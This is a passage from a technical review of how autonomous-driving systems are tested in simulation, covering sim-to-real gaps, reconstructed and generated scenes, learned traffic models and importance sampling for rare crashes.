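|---|---|---|---|
| Dave-2, simulated | 0.650 | 0.583 | 0.710 |
| Chauffeur, simulated | 0.733 | 0.588 | 0.700 |
| Epoch, simulated | 0.561 | 0.428 | 0.571 |
| Dave-2, redrawn | 0.391 | 0.377 | 0.457 |
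| Chauffeur, redrawn | 0.417 | 0.337 | 0.422 |
| Epoch, redrawn | 0.469 | 0.521 | 0.450 |

The combination did best in four of the six cases, though by no more than 0.01 in two of them. For Epoch with redrawn images, it did worse than either simulator alone. It was more dependable as protection against choosing the wrong simulator, because it beat the worse of the two in five cases and a tester without a twin would not know which one was worse.

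Multiplying the failure rates reduces false alarms but increases false confidence. If a network fails on half the roads in both simulators and in the twin, the combination predicts a failure rate of only a quarter. If a failure appears in just one simulator, the combination predicts a rate of zero. Biagiola and colleagues accepted this because companies have a limited budget for physical tests and want to spend it on the failures most likely to be real. A company deciding whether a car is safe to release would instead have reason to investigate every failure that either simulator produced.

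Near misses were also informative, since a car that only just stays in its lane in one simulator may leave it in another. For the version of Chauffeur trained on simulated images, the researchers scored how well results from the simulators predicted which groups of roads would contain failures in the twin. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the combined failure rates scored 0.742, while a measure of how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane scored 0.940.

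The twin was itself a simulator, modeled on the Donkey Car, an electric car at one-sixteenth scale. The physical car did not drive any of the test roads, so the researchers relied on earlier evidence that the networks steered similarly in the twin and on the physical car.

### From the twin to the physical car

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella supplied that evidence in *Mind the Gap!* (2021), but their other results are less favourable to the twin. They drove a Donkey Car at up to 5 km/h around an 11-metre track, built a simulated copy of the track from a photograph, and matched the simulated camera to the real one in height, field of view and frame rate. They trained Dave-2, Chauffeur and Epoch separately for each environment, and every network could complete 50 laps without leaving the track.

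On ordinary laps, the simulator and the physical car had statistically indistinguishable distributions of steering angles. The distributions of the car's position on the track differed significantly for all three networks, although the difference was negligible for Epoch. The physical car also took a more jagged path. Comparing only steering angles would have overstated how closely the simulator matched the car.

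The researchers then altered the camera images as the car drove, using 19 effects at five strengths each. With three networks, this gave 285 one-lap tests, which they ran in both environments. They scored each failure by how early the car left the track and whether it recovered. The scores were the same in 58% of tests, worse on the physical car in 27%, and worse in simulation in 15%.

Counting only whether the car stayed on the track gives approximately these results:

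| | Passed on the physical car | Failed on the physical car |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in simulation | 61 | 25 |
| Failed in simulation | 18 | 181 |

(The top row comes from the paper, and the bottom row follows by subtraction. The figures are approximate because the paper gives 86 simulated passes in one place and 88 in another.)

The physical car failed 25 of the 86 tests passed in simulation, a false confidence rate of 29%. It passed 18 of the 199 tests failed in simulation, a false alarm rate of 9%. Both rates depend on how hard the tests were. As a share of the physical car's results, false alarms were more frequent, since the simulator missed 12% of the tests the car failed and raised a false alarm on 23% of those it passed.

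Suppose the simulator made errors at those same rates in 1,000 easier tests, and the physical car would fail only 10 of them. The simulator would catch about nine of the 10 failures but also raise about 226 false alarms. Only about 4% of its reported failures would be real, while nearly all of its passes would be correct. A tester therefore can't apply this experiment's 29% or 9% to another set of tests, even with the same simulator.

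The simulator also overestimated the networks' performance under some conditions and underestimated it under others. With changes to brightness, contrast or colour saturation, the networks passed 18 of 45 tests in simulation but seven on the car. With reduced image resolution, they passed 30 of 45 in simulation and 35 on the car. Applying the same correction to all simulated results would therefore make one of these errors worse.

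The direction also reversed for adversarial attacks, which alter the image with a pattern calculated to mislead the network. The result was worse in simulation in 16 of 36 such tests, and worse on the car in none. Chauffeur failed eight of its 12 tests in simulation and none on the car. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noise in real images disrupts the pattern.

They attribute the wider gap partly to physical effects the simulator left out, such as changes in light, battery voltage, friction, and the delay between a command and the movement of the wheels. The experiment can't separate these causes from differences in training, because the car and the simulator never ran the same network. Each test was also a single lap, so some of the disagreements may have been due to chance.

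The researchers found a way to choose which simulated passes to repeat on the car. They ran the network many times on each image with random parts of it switched off, and treated a wide spread of steering angles as a sign of uncertainty. Of the 86 simulated passes, repeating only the 42 with higher uncertainty would have revealed 21 of the 25 failures that the simulator missed. They chose the uncertainty cutoff using the same data, so the method may do less well on new tests.

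### Full-size cars

A small car at walking pace has real sensors and motors, but its weight, tyres and stopping distance are very different from those of a car on a road. In the survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 76 of the 235 studies used a full-size vehicle. Fremont and colleagues, for example, specified scenarios in simulation, ran matching ones with a real vehicle, and compared the vehicle's paths and collisions.

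Tettamanti and colleagues drove a real car among simulated traffic and compared its behaviour with a full simulation of the same manoeuvres. The car's brakes, tyres and steering are real in this arrangement, but the other road users are still simulated, so their behaviour may be as unrealistic as in a full simulation.

Studies compare paths or speeds much more often than test outcomes such as pass or failure. According to the survey's lists, eight studies reported pass, failure or disengagement rates, and only three of those used a full-size vehicle.

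Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, requires physical checks of the simulations used in its virtual tests. The tests allow the simulated car to have perfect information about its surroundings. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that a good result therefore does not show that the car's sensors would detect an obstacle.

### Synthetic collisions and real ones in California

Researchers can also examine realism by comparing whole collections of events. *Synthetic versus real* (Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi, 2025) compares 1,049 simulated collisions with 282 real ones. The simulated collisions came from DeepScenario, a public dataset whose builders ran Baidu's Apollo driving software in the SVL simulator on a map of San Francisco and searched for dangerous situations. The real collisions came from reports that companies testing automated cars had to file with California's Department of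 Motor Vehicles. The researchers left out 254 reports in which a human was driving.

They could extract five attributes from both sources. The last column below, calculated from their percentages, is the share of synthetic collisions that would have to change category to match the real distribution.

| Attribute | Real collisions | Synthetic collisions | Share that would have to move |
|---|---|---|---|
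| Weather | 87% clear, 5% rain | 51% clear, 49% rain | 44% |
| Road surface | 6% wet | 49% wet | 43% |
| Type of collision | 63% rear-end, 17% side swipe, 0.4% pedestrian | 41% rear-end, 35% side swipe, 10% pedestrian | 29% |
| Lighting | 63% daylight | 50% daylight | 17% |
| Road condition | 97% nothing unusual | 100% nothing unusual | 3% |

The small difference in road condition is misleading because nine of the real collisions involved an obstruction, roadworks, a narrowed road or holes, and DeepScenario contained none of these. DeepScenario's lead author told the researchers that SVL could not simulate many unusual road conditions.

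The differences in weather, surface and lighting mostly reflect design choices in DeepScenario. It uses clear weather and rain equally, and 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. equally. The road is wet whenever it rains, so the first two rows largely show the same difference.

The equal split is a useful check on the simulator. If rain made driving harder in SVL, more than half of the collisions would probably have happened in rain, but only 49% did. Apollo may have handled the rain well, or the simulated rain may have had too little effect on the sensors and tyres. Song and colleagues raise a similar concern about darkness, where just under half of the collisions also happened.

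The real collisions are also an imperfect standard. San Francisco had rain or other precipitation on about 19% of days, but only 5% of the real collisions happened in rain. The companies may have done little testing in rain, and most hours of a rainy day may be dry, so this gap doesn't show that automated cars drive better in rain. The collision reports also involve several companies' driving systems, and the researchers could not match any of them to Apollo, so some of the differences between real and simulated collisions may come from the driving software rather than the simulator.

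### Unrealistic or not yet recorded

Song and colleagues also measured how far each synthetic collision was from the nearest real one. They described each collision with 32 zeros and ones, one for each possible attribute value, and removed duplicates. This left 40 different real combinations and 24 synthetic ones. After compressing each description to six numbers, they found that 17 of the 24 synthetic combinations exactly matched a real one. The other seven were at most 1.07 from their nearest real neighbour. Since one real collision was 1.40 from its nearest neighbour, they considered all the synthetic collisions similar to real ones.

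This standard is lenient because a limit of 1.40 allows two collisions to differ by roughly one whole attribute. Collisions that differ in one attribute have two different digits, which puts them √2, or about 1.41, apart before compression. Removing duplicates also discards how often each collision occurred, so the 106 synthetic collisions with pedestrians had no more influence than a handful would have had.

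Seven synthetic combinations had no exact match in the real reports, including some in which the car hit a pedestrian in the rain. This is weak evidence that they are unrealistic, because the researchers had only 282 reports. Those reports include one collision with a pedestrian and 14 collisions in rain. If the two were unrelated, a collision with a pedestrian in the rain would appear about once in every 5,700 reports.

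A close match is also weak evidence of realism. DeepScenario's lead author mentioned that SVL could throw a vehicle into the air abnormally after a collision. If this happened after a rear-end collision on a clear, dry day, the simulated collision would have the same five attribute values as one of the most common real collisions, so its distance from the real data would be zero.

If events were described with enough attributes, a car that flies into the air after a light bump would be far from anything in an ordinary set of recordings, but so would a real surprise, such as the fighter jet crossing a road in Koopman's example. Distance from the recordings measures how unfamiliar an event is, so it cannot separate impossible events from possible ones that nobody has recorded yet.

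Other evidence can sometimes show whether a simulated event is realistic. Physics rules out a cyclist who stops within half a metre, and Song and colleagues cite earlier work that checks whether vehicles could physically perform the manoeuvres in a scenario. They also recommend running the same conditions in several simulators and investigating any disagreement. Agreement is less informative, since two simulators can contain the same error. Police reports can help with events that are new to automated cars but familiar from human driving, such as hitting a pedestrian in the rain. Engineers can stage some of the remaining events on a test track, with a dummy in place of the pedestrian.

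The behaviour of other road users is harder to check. A simulated pedestrian might step off the kerb, turn back and then run into the road. This is physically possible, and a test track can show how the car would respond, but neither physics nor a track test can show whether a real pedestrian would do the same in front of that car.

Even a realistic collision may not reveal a fault in the driving system, because a perfect driver might not have avoided it either. Sun and colleagues, whose work Song and colleagues discuss, removed scenarios in which a collision was already unavoidable at the start. Such scenarios could happen on a real road, and their simulated results could be correct.

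## Extending recorded driving by replay, reconstruction and rare-event sampling

Unlike an invented scenario, a test that starts from a recording corresponds to real driving for at least its first moment. Engineers can then change where the ego vehicle goes, what other road users do, or how often dangerous moments occur. Each change lets the test cover more than the recording did, but leaves less of the recording to compare the test with.

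### Shifting the camera in a recorded drive

The smallest change to recorded driving is to let the car move within its recorded lane. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulator that did this for PilotNet, a later version of NVIDIA's 2016 lane-keeping network. As in the 2016 tests, the simulator, called the Augmented Resimulator, warped recorded frames to match the network's steering, starting from the frame nearest to the car's simulated position. If the car strayed too far from the recorded path, the frames no longer showed enough of the scene to warp, so the simulator returned the car to the centre of the road. A wheel touching a lane boundary counted as a failure, and the main score was the average distance between failures.

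Because the images came from a real camera, they contained glare, road textures and lens effects that are hard to reproduce in hand-built graphics. Engineers could also rerun the stretch where a real drive had gone wrong. They couldn't change the time of day or have the car take an exit that the human driver had passed. The tests covered new positions on the road, but no new roads, weather or traffic.

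For several versions of the network, higher scores in the resimulator corresponded to better driving on the road. Then, in mid-2019, the scores kept rising while the real car became less stable. The engineers got a clue when networks trained only to stay in their lane perfectly followed recorded lane changes that had been included in the tests by accident.

The networks were steering by distortions in the images. Because the warping treated the scene as flat, a lamppost leaned further as the simulated car moved away from the human driver's path. PilotNet had trained on images warped in the same way, so it could learn to steer towards the human's path by reducing the distortion, which is absent on a real road. The networks also steered by the warping in synthetic scenes that really were flat, apparently using traces too small for a person to see.

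To measure the effect, Bojarski and colleagues recorded the same New Jersey parkway twice, once with the driver near the left edge of the lane and once near the right. An unaffected network should take the same position in the lane both times. The score was the percentage of the driver's offset that the network copied, so a network half a metre off centre when the driver was a metre off on the same side scored 50%. Networks trained to imitate the human path often scored above 50%. When the engineers trained on hand-labelled lane centres instead, the score fell below 5% and the real car drove well again.

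The simulator therefore gave false confidence even though it used real footage. Its scores also stopped matching performance on the road after the engineers had been choosing networks by them for long enough.

### Rebuilding the scene in three dimensions

Warping distorts a lamppost because a photograph doesn't record how far away anything is. Neural reconstruction recovers the missing depth by combining many images of the same place. One approach, the radiance field, trains a network to give the colour and density of any point in space. To compute a pixel, the renderer follows a line from the camera into the scene and adds up the colours along it.

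A faster approach, Gaussian splatting, replaces the network with a cloud of soft-edged coloured blobs. Each blob has a position, size, rotation, opacity and colour. The renderer projects the blobs onto the image and blends them from front to back:

pixel colour = sum over all blobs i of cᵢ × αᵢ × (product of (1 − αⱼ) over all nearer blobs j)

Here cᵢ is the colour of blob i and αᵢ its opacity at that pixel. If two blobs each have an opacity of 0.6, the nearer one provides 60% of the pixel's colour and the one behind it provides 24%, which is 0.6 of the remaining 40%.

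To build the scene, the software starts with a rough cloud of blobs, often based on laser scans. It renders the cloud from every recorded camera position, compares the results with the photographs, and adjusts the blobs to reduce the difference. Blobs hidden from all of those positions don't affect the comparison, so the far side of a parked van may be missing or smeared even when the reconstruction reproduces every photograph well.

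NVIDIA's *Scaling Neural Reconstruction for Closed-Loop Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, written with the carmaker Li Auto, describes how this works in production. NVIDIA's system, NuRec, puts the road, the background, vehicles, pedestrians and the sky in separate layers, so a tester can delete a recorded car or move it by moving its blobs. NuRec reconstructs about three scenes an hour on one graphics processor, and NVIDIA builds 4,000 scenes a day.

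*Instant NuRec* (2026) describes a newer, much faster version, in which a network trained on about 40,000 driving clips predicts all the blobs at once instead of adjusting them scene by scene. It takes about 1.5 seconds for a scene lasting 10 to 20 seconds, so computing time is no longer much of an obstacle to turning a fleet's recordings into simulations. But the network doesn't invent content, so a company still needs a recording of every place and event it wants to rebuild.

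### How far the car can leave the recorded path

Image quality falls as the simulated camera moves away from the recorded one. *DriveSplat* (2025) compared five reconstruction methods using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much the statistics of rendered images differ from those of real images, so lower values are better.

| Shift of the camera | FID, best to worst of five methods |
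|---|---|
| 1 metre | 35.8 to 41.8 |
| 2 metres | 50.0 to 61.9 |
| 5 metres | 149.3 to 155.9 |

With a 2-metre shift, the best method had a clear lead, but at 5 metres, more than the width of a typical lane, all five were about equally bad. More recently, *Drive2Gauss* (2026) tested shifts of up to 4 metres. Lane boundaries and vehicle outlines survived small shifts, but every method still got worse as the shift grew.

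FID compares whole collections of images, so it is a poor measure of whether each object is in the right place. A sharp picture with a lane line half a metre out of position could still score well. Checking positions requires a real photograph from the new viewpoint. *Para-Lane* (2025) collected such photographs by driving a camera car along three parallel lanes at each of 25 sites. It built each scene from one lane, rendered the view from another, and compared the result with the photographs taken there.

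With standard Gaussian splatting, the average squared pixel error was about 3.9 times as large in the adjacent lane as in the recorded one, and about 4.7 times as large two lanes away. (These ratios follow from the paper's figures of 22.99, 17.05 and 16.26 decibels.) Building the scene from the lanes on both sides reduced the adjacent-lane ratio to about 2.7. A company can therefore extend the usable area by recording a road more than once, but only for the parts that don't move. The researchers had removed all cars and pedestrians before making the comparison.

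Moving vehicles are harder to reconstruct because the recording car may see them from only one side. *RECAST* (2026) points out that they can look unrealistic from unrecorded angles, and that this can disturb the driving system under test. It replaces them with complete vehicles generated from the recorded images. NVIDIA has a similar tool and a network called Harmonizer that cleans up rendered frames. According to NVIDIA, Harmonizer makes frames look better. Unless engineers retrain it for the cameras in use, however, the company says it usually lowers measured image quality and the performance of the systems that process the frames. It also cannot recover parts of a scene that were never reconstructed.

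These limits matter most in emergencies. The images are still good when a lane-keeping network drifts by half a metre, but a car that swerves into the next lane to avoid a pedestrian leaves the area with good images within a second or two. The tester then has to judge the swerve, which is the most important part of the test, from the worst images.

Li Auto checks for this by letting its driving system drive through a reconstructed scene and comparing its path with the recorded one. A large difference suggests that the reconstruction has changed the system's behaviour. This check works only for unaltered scenes. If the tester adds a pedestrian, for example, the car should depart from the recorded path, so a difference no longer indicates a fault in the images.

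### The scenes that come with AlpaSim

AlpaSim is NVIDIA's open-source simulator for closed-loop tests in reconstructed scenes. Separate programs render the images, model the car's physics and run the driving system, so users can replace one without changing the others. For example, *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) replaces the NuRec renderer with a generative model.

In March 2026, NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026) reported more than 900 available scenes. At 20 seconds each, that is about five hours of driving. NVIDIA's NuRec dataset has since grown to more than 1,500 scenes, or just over eight hours. NVIDIA's public collection of recordings is about 200 times as large, with 310,895 clips of the same length from 25 countries. Users can also reconstruct their own recordings.

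The choice of scenes matters as much as their number. NVIDIA's promotional page *Which simulation tools for autonomous driving include hundreds of pre-built challenging scenarios* (2026) says that the original scenes focus on rare events such as cut-ins, bad weather and encounters with pedestrians. It doesn't say how often these events occur on real roads or how likely a clip was to be chosen, so a tester cannot convert a pass rate on these scenes into a failure rate on the road. Li Auto comes closer to making this possible because it gathers statistics on the scenes its customers' cars encounter and uses the real distance between human interventions as a benchmark when it builds its library.

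The number of scenes also limits what passing every scene would show. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the open-source driving system openpilot to AlpaSim, used 433 scenes for its local tests and ran each one once. Even if those scenes were a random sample of real driving, passing all of them would rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 0.7% per scene.

Simulating recorded scenes makes some artifacts easy to find, because the human driver's path should normally pass the test. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026), a competition with private test scenes from nine countries, lists a defect that could trigger violations in some scenes even when the car followed the recorded path. The organisers corrected it, and in October they fixed another defect that had wrongly failed cars for leaving their corridor and rescored all the official entries.

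### Traffic that reacts

In the competition track that *Lao Siji* used, the other road users replay their recorded movements. If the ego vehicle brakes where the human driver did not, the car behind continues as recorded and may hit it. *Lao Siji* reports at-fault collisions separately, which excludes some of these artificial collisions from the count. But the simulation still leaves out how a real driver behind might have reacted, such as by braking, honking or pulling out to overtake, and the ego vehicle would then have had to respond.

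Traffic models supply such reactions. The simplest use fixed rules, such as the Intelligent Driver Model, which computes a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap ahead and how quickly that gap is closing. A learned traffic model is a neural network trained on recorded movements. It uses the map and the recent positions of nearby road users to generate what each does next, and the simulator repeats this as the scene develops.

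Li Auto uses replayed traffic for its standard tests because the results are easier to reproduce. It mostly reserves traffic models for complex interactions it has too few recordings of, such as cut-ins, near misses and emergency braking. A learned model also has the fewest examples of these situations to learn from.

The mathematics of training shows why this is a problem. Suppose a model assigns probability pₖ to each kind of behaviour k, and that kind makes up a share fₖ of the recordings. A common way to train the model is to minimise its average loss:

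average loss = −(sum over all k of fₖ × ln pₖ)

The loss is lowest when every pₖ equals fₖ. If one driver in 100,000 swerves across two lanes to reach an exit, a perfectly trained model will produce this swerve once in 100,000 cases. A tester who runs the model unchanged will wait as long to see the swerve as they would on a real road.

Training also does little to correct the probability the model gives the swerve. If that probability is a tenth of the true value, the model's average loss rises by only 0.000014, which its other errors can easily hide. If the swerve never appears in the recordings, the loss is lowest when the model gives it a probability of zero.

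*SimScale* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that safety-critical cases are underrepresented in human driving data, and generates new situations from existing recordings to compensate. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) explains that in ordinary driving, a car's current speed predicts most of its future speed. A driving network can therefore learn to keep its speed and then brake too late when the car ahead slows down. A traffic model trained on similar data could plausibly learn the same habit, which would cause crashes that attentive human drivers would have avoided.

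Learned traffic models produce far too many crashes. In *AutoWorld*, Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart (2026) compared their traffic model with six earlier ones on nuPlan, a large set of recorded drives. The earlier models had collision rates between 23.81 and 36.93, and AutoWorld had 8.14. A learned model can therefore produce too little of the dangerous behaviour seen on real roads and still cause many crashes through its own mistakes. Testers can't use its crash rate to estimate the rate on real roads.

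### Sampling dangerous events more often

If a traffic model did give each event its correct probability, a tester could avoid the long wait by importance sampling, which corrects for the extra dangerous events by weighting each result. Let p(x) be the real probability of a sequence of events x, and q(x) the probability with which the tester draws it. After n simulations, the estimated failure rate is

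(1 / n) × sum over all failed runs of p(x) / q(x).

Suppose the car ahead brakes hard in 1 of every 10,000 ten-second segments, and the network hits it in 10% of those cases. If the network never fails otherwise, its failure rate is 1 in 100,000 segments. With ordinary random sampling, a tester would need about 9.6 million simulations to estimate this rate to within 20%.

If the tester instead makes the car ahead brake hard in half of the simulations, each of those runs gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002. Out of 2,000 simulations, about 1,000 include hard braking and about 100 end in a crash. The estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.0002 / 2,000, which is again 1 in 100,000. This estimate is about as precise as the one from 9.6 million ordinary simulations, but it takes almost 5,000 times fewer runs.

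The reduction in test runs depends on knowing which conditions cause failures. Suppose the network also fails, for some unrelated reason, in 1 of every 100,000 segments without hard braking. The true failure rate is then about 2 in 100,000. The tester's 1,000 runs without hard braking have a 99% chance of missing the second fault, which leaves the estimate at about 1 in 100,000. If one run does reveal the fault, that run has a weight of about 2, and the estimate jumps to about 100 in 100,000. The estimates average to the true rate over many test campaigns, but nearly every individual campaign gives an estimate that looks precise and is about half the true rate.

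### From highway traffic to whole simulated cities

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues applied importance sampling to a complete driving system in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018). They fitted a model of human driving to recorded highway traffic and searched for dangerous scenarios with the cross-entropy method, which runs a batch of simulations, picks out the ones that came closest to a crash, shifts sampling towards them and repeats. Their evaluation was 2 to 20 times as fast as ordinary random sampling. The invented example saves far more because its tester already knows which event is dangerous and can trigger it with a single setting.

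Longer simulations with more cars make the weights harder to control. A traffic model chooses an action for every car at every step, and the weight of a run is the product of the ratios p/q for all those choices. Over 100 choices, a ratio of 1.1 each time gives a weight of about 13,800, while a ratio of 0.9 gives about 0.00003. A few runs with huge weights can then determine the whole estimate.

One remedy is to change the odds only at the steps where it matters. If the ratio is 1.1 at three steps and 1 at all the others, the weight is only 1.33. Feng, Sun and colleagues used this idea in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). They trained a network by trial and error, known as reinforcement learning, to decide when the surrounding cars should do something dangerous. They removed uncritical moments from its training data and joined the critical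 ones together. This addresses the curse of rarity, which Liu and Feng, both part of the study, had described.

The trained traffic made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast. The researchers also drove a real automated car on test tracks while the simulator surrounded it with virtual traffic. Their speed-up isn't directly comparable with the 2018 one because the two studies tested different driving systems and estimated the rates of different events.

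*TeraSim* (2025) extends this work into an open-source traffic simulator that connects to other companies' driving software and physics simulators. It generates stationary and moving hazards to look for unknown failures as well as estimate crash rates.

### Errors that the weights cannot correct

A speed-up makes an estimate settle faster, but the estimate can still settle on the wrong value. In the hard-braking example, the tester took the figure of 1 in 10,000 from a traffic model. If drivers on the roads in question brake hard in 1 of every 2,000 segments, the network's failure rate is five times the estimate. More simulations would bring the result closer to the wrong number, because every weight contains the same error.

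Importance sampling doesn't reduce the unseen mass, because it can't account for events that the traffic model cannot produce. A model fitted only to the movements of cars, for example, gives zero probability to a mattress falling off a roof rack, so a search within the model will never find that event. A tester could add the mattress by hand, and if the car then crashed, that would be a genuine finding. But the weight of the run would be zero divided by q, so the crash would add nothing to the estimated failure rate.

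Many learned models give at least a tiny probability to almost any movement of a car, including movements nobody has recorded, so a search for failures can reach those movements too. But the network extrapolates the probabilities of unrecorded movements from its data, and the tester has no recordings to check them against, so a weight calculated from such a probability can be wrong by any factor.

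### Steering simulated traffic towards collisions

A tester who only wants to find failures does not need the weights, and the main difficulty is causing varied, believable collisions. AutoWorld, which first appeared in March 2026, generates traffic in two stages. A world model trained on unlabelled laser scans predicts which parts of the surrounding space will be occupied over the next few seconds. A second network then uses this prediction to generate a path for each road user. Because the world model learns from scans, it can pick up how a hidden side street affects drivers' behaviour, which a plain list of vehicle positions leaves out.

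To avoid generating the same future over and over, AutoWorld scores each set of samples for diversity. It puts the similarity between every pair of samples into a table Λ, a matrix, and calculates

diversity score = det(Λ) / det(Λ + I),

where det is the determinant and I the identity matrix. For two samples with similarity s, this comes to (1 − s²) / (4 − s²). Two samples with nothing in common score 0.25, two with a similarity of 0.9 score about 0.06, and two identical ones score zero. During generation, AutoWorld pushes the samples in the direction that raises the score.

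A quality factor between 0 and 1 keeps this from producing nonsense. If two completely different samples each have a quality of 0.5, their score drops from 0.25 to 0.04, below that of the two similar samples with full quality. For the world model, quality depends on how close a sample is to the training data. AutoWorld also lowers the quality of paths that involve collisions, impossible motion or leaving the road. In ordinary simulation, these adjustments remove many artifacts, but they also discourage the kinds of crash that happen on real roads and keep variety close to that of the recordings.

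In a later version of the paper, Pourkeshavarz and colleagues steered the traffic towards collisions deliberately and compared the result with Nexus, one of the earlier models:

| | Adversarial collision rate | Unintended collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| AutoWorld | 41.84 | 7.03 |
| Nexus | 36.12 | 23.68 |

AutoWorld caused intended collisions only somewhat more often than Nexus, but it caused far fewer unintended ones. Nexus produced about three intended collisions for every two unintended ones, while AutoWorld produced about six for every one. An engineer reviewing AutoWorld's crashes would therefore waste much less time on accidental ones. Without diversity sampling, AutoWorld's rate of intended collisions was 34.56, slightly below that of Nexus, so its advantage in causing them depends on spreading out the samples. The researchers also describe the resulting scenarios as diverse, but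 that doesn't show that they match real roads.

A collision rate of 41.84 also says nothing about how dangerous a driving system is, because the traffic was trying to crash.

AutoWorld's realism measure on nuPlan compares only how hard and how abruptly simulated and recorded vehicles accelerate, forwards and sideways. AutoWorld scored 0.266 and Nexus 0.318, where lower is better. Separate measures cover collisions, driving in the wrong direction, leaving the road (such as driving along the pavement) and physically impossible motion (such as stopping within half a metre).

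These measures would be much less likely to catch a car that runs a red light at a steady 50 km/h. Its acceleration is zero, it stays on the road, and it drives in the right direction. If it doesn't hit anyone, it scores the same as a car passing through on green. Some real drivers run red lights, so the manoeuvre may be realistic, but the score doesn't show whether the model produces it at one junction in a thousand or one in ten.

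## Generative simulators and conditions no fleet has recorded

A traffic model fitted to a fleet's recordings cannot produce a mattress falling off a roof rack, and if no car filmed one, there are no images to reconstruct it from. World models can draw on other footage because their developers first train them on general video. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a world model that can simulate a tornado, a flooded street and an encounter with an elephant. The company says the model lets it explore situations its fleet never directly observed.

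### From general video to a driving simulator

Developers start with a network that generates video of all kinds. A common way to train one is to mix a real video x with random noise ε:

noisy video = (1 − t) × x + t × ε

Here t is between 0 and 1, and a higher t means less of the video remains. The network receives the noisy video and learns to predict ε − x, the change that would turn the video into noise. To generate a new video, the program starts from pure noise and applies the predicted change in reverse, usually over several steps.

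At this stage, the developers want variety. For the general-purpose models in *Cosmos 3* (2026), NVIDIA used 347.7 million video clips, selected from about 3 billion source videos.

The developers then train the models further on driving. For OmniDreams, NVIDIA trained an earlier Cosmos model on about 21,500 more hours of driving from 15 countries. Waymo started from Genie 3, a general-purpose world model built by Google DeepMind, and trained it to generate lidar scans (distances measured with laser pulses) as well as camera images. OmniDreams generates only camera images.

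A simulator also has to respond to the car. In the closed-loop tests that *NVIDIA OmniDreams* describes, the AlpaSim simulator moves the car according to the driving system's plan. It then draws a simple view of the road from the car's new position, with lane lines, signs and a box for each road user. OmniDreams generates realistic images from this drawing, a real first image, roughly the last second of images it generated, and a text prompt that sets the weather, lighting and time of day.

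Waymo's model has similar controls. Engineers can specify the car's driving actions, give a description in words, or set the layout of roads, signals and other road users. By changing the driving actions, they can check whether a car that yielded in a recorded drive could safely have gone ahead.

A world model generates each image from earlier generated images, so its scenes can drift away from realism. NVIDIA reduces this drift by training the model on its own output as well as on real video, but some remains. In 20-second runs, the Fréchet video distance (FVD), a counterpart of FID for video where lower is better, rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five. At an earlier stage of training, the model scored 409.2 in the last five seconds.

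OmniDreams also generates images in batches, and the car's path is fixed while each batch plays. In the four-camera version, a batch lasts 533 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 7.4 metres. If a pedestrian steps out just after a batch begins, the driving system cannot change its plan until the next batch. In the braking example above, a delay of a tenth of a second turned a pass into a crash, so some crashes in sudden emergencies could be artifacts of batching.

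### Conditions from other people's cameras

Waymo argues that most simulation models in the industry learn only from the driving data their developers collect, which limits them to what one fleet has recorded. Genie 3 learned from a much larger and more diverse set of videos. Waymo's example clips include the Golden Gate Bridge under light snow, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, a lion, a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume and a tumbleweed the size of a car.

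The clips show that the model can depict far more than a fleet is likely to record. People have filmed tornadoes, floods and elephants many times, but Waymo's cars have not recorded them. A world model supplements a company's recordings with footage from a great many other cameras. This greatly increases coverage, including of practical hazards such as flooded roads, which have led to a robotaxi recall. But the training data still contain nothing about events that no one has filmed.

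The model can combine familiar things in new ways, as in Waymo's clip of a tropical street lined with palm trees and covered in snow. Such combinations may be the most useful addition a world model makes to a fleet's recordings, but they are also the hardest of its outputs to trust, because the training video may show snow and palm trees separately without showing how snow settles on a palm tree.

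As with other simulators, someone usually has to think of an unusual condition before the model generates it. The model could probably draw a fighter jet crossing a road, but few testers would request one. The alternative is to generate scenes at random and look through them.

The training video also doesn't reflect how often conditions occur on real roads. People are probably more likely to film a tornado than drizzle, and developers change the proportions further. NVIDIA removed near-duplicates from the Cosmos 3 data and rejected images with low aesthetic scores. For OmniDreams, it increased the share of rare weather, construction zones and vulnerable road users such as pedestrians and cyclists. These choices make sense for training, but testers can't use the model's output to estimate p(x), the real probability of an event.

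Some of the filtering may remove scenes that a tester wants. NVIDIA discarded OmniDreams clips in which its software labeled the objects with very low confidence. This keeps bad labels out of the training data, but it could also remove clips of objects that the software had rarely encountered.

### Rare driving scenes from a hand-built simulator

NVIDIA found that even 347.7 million clips gave Cosmos 3 too little exposure to rare driving situations, so it generated another 264,000 clips (about 1,467 hours) with a conventional simulator. A language model turns a written request into a simulated scene, and the simulator varies the time of day, clouds, road surface, and which vehicles and pedestrians appear. About a third of the generated clips show a vehicle cutting in, 9.2% show weather that reduces visibility, and 2.7% show an emergency vehicle.

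All these clips use just nine maps, ten categories of vehicle, eight pedestrian models and three variations of pedestrian animation. A world model may therefore have learned some of its rare scenes from a hand-built simulator, along with that simulator's limits. Testers who switch to a world model to avoid those limits may not avoid them completely.

NVIDIA checked whether the clips added something new by converting them and its general video into embeddings and measuring how similar each clip was to the nearest cluster of general video. The average similarity was 0.667 for the synthetic driving clips and 0.796 for a sample of the general video. NVIDIA concludes that the synthetic clips fill gaps in the general video. The lower similarity could also come from the clips' computer-generated appearance, because a clip can score low either for looking unrealistic or for showing something the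 recorded video lacks.

The effect on driving video was small and mixed. When NVIDIA trained a model further on these clips alone, its score for driving scenes on a video benchmark fell from 70.86 to 70.48. Adding all five of NVIDIA's synthetic datasets raised it to 71.19, while a dataset of digital people, with no traffic scenarios, raised it to 71.33. Differences this small may be partly due to chance, but they are little evidence that simulating more rare traffic makes a world model better at generating traffic.

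### Pictures, physics and laser scans

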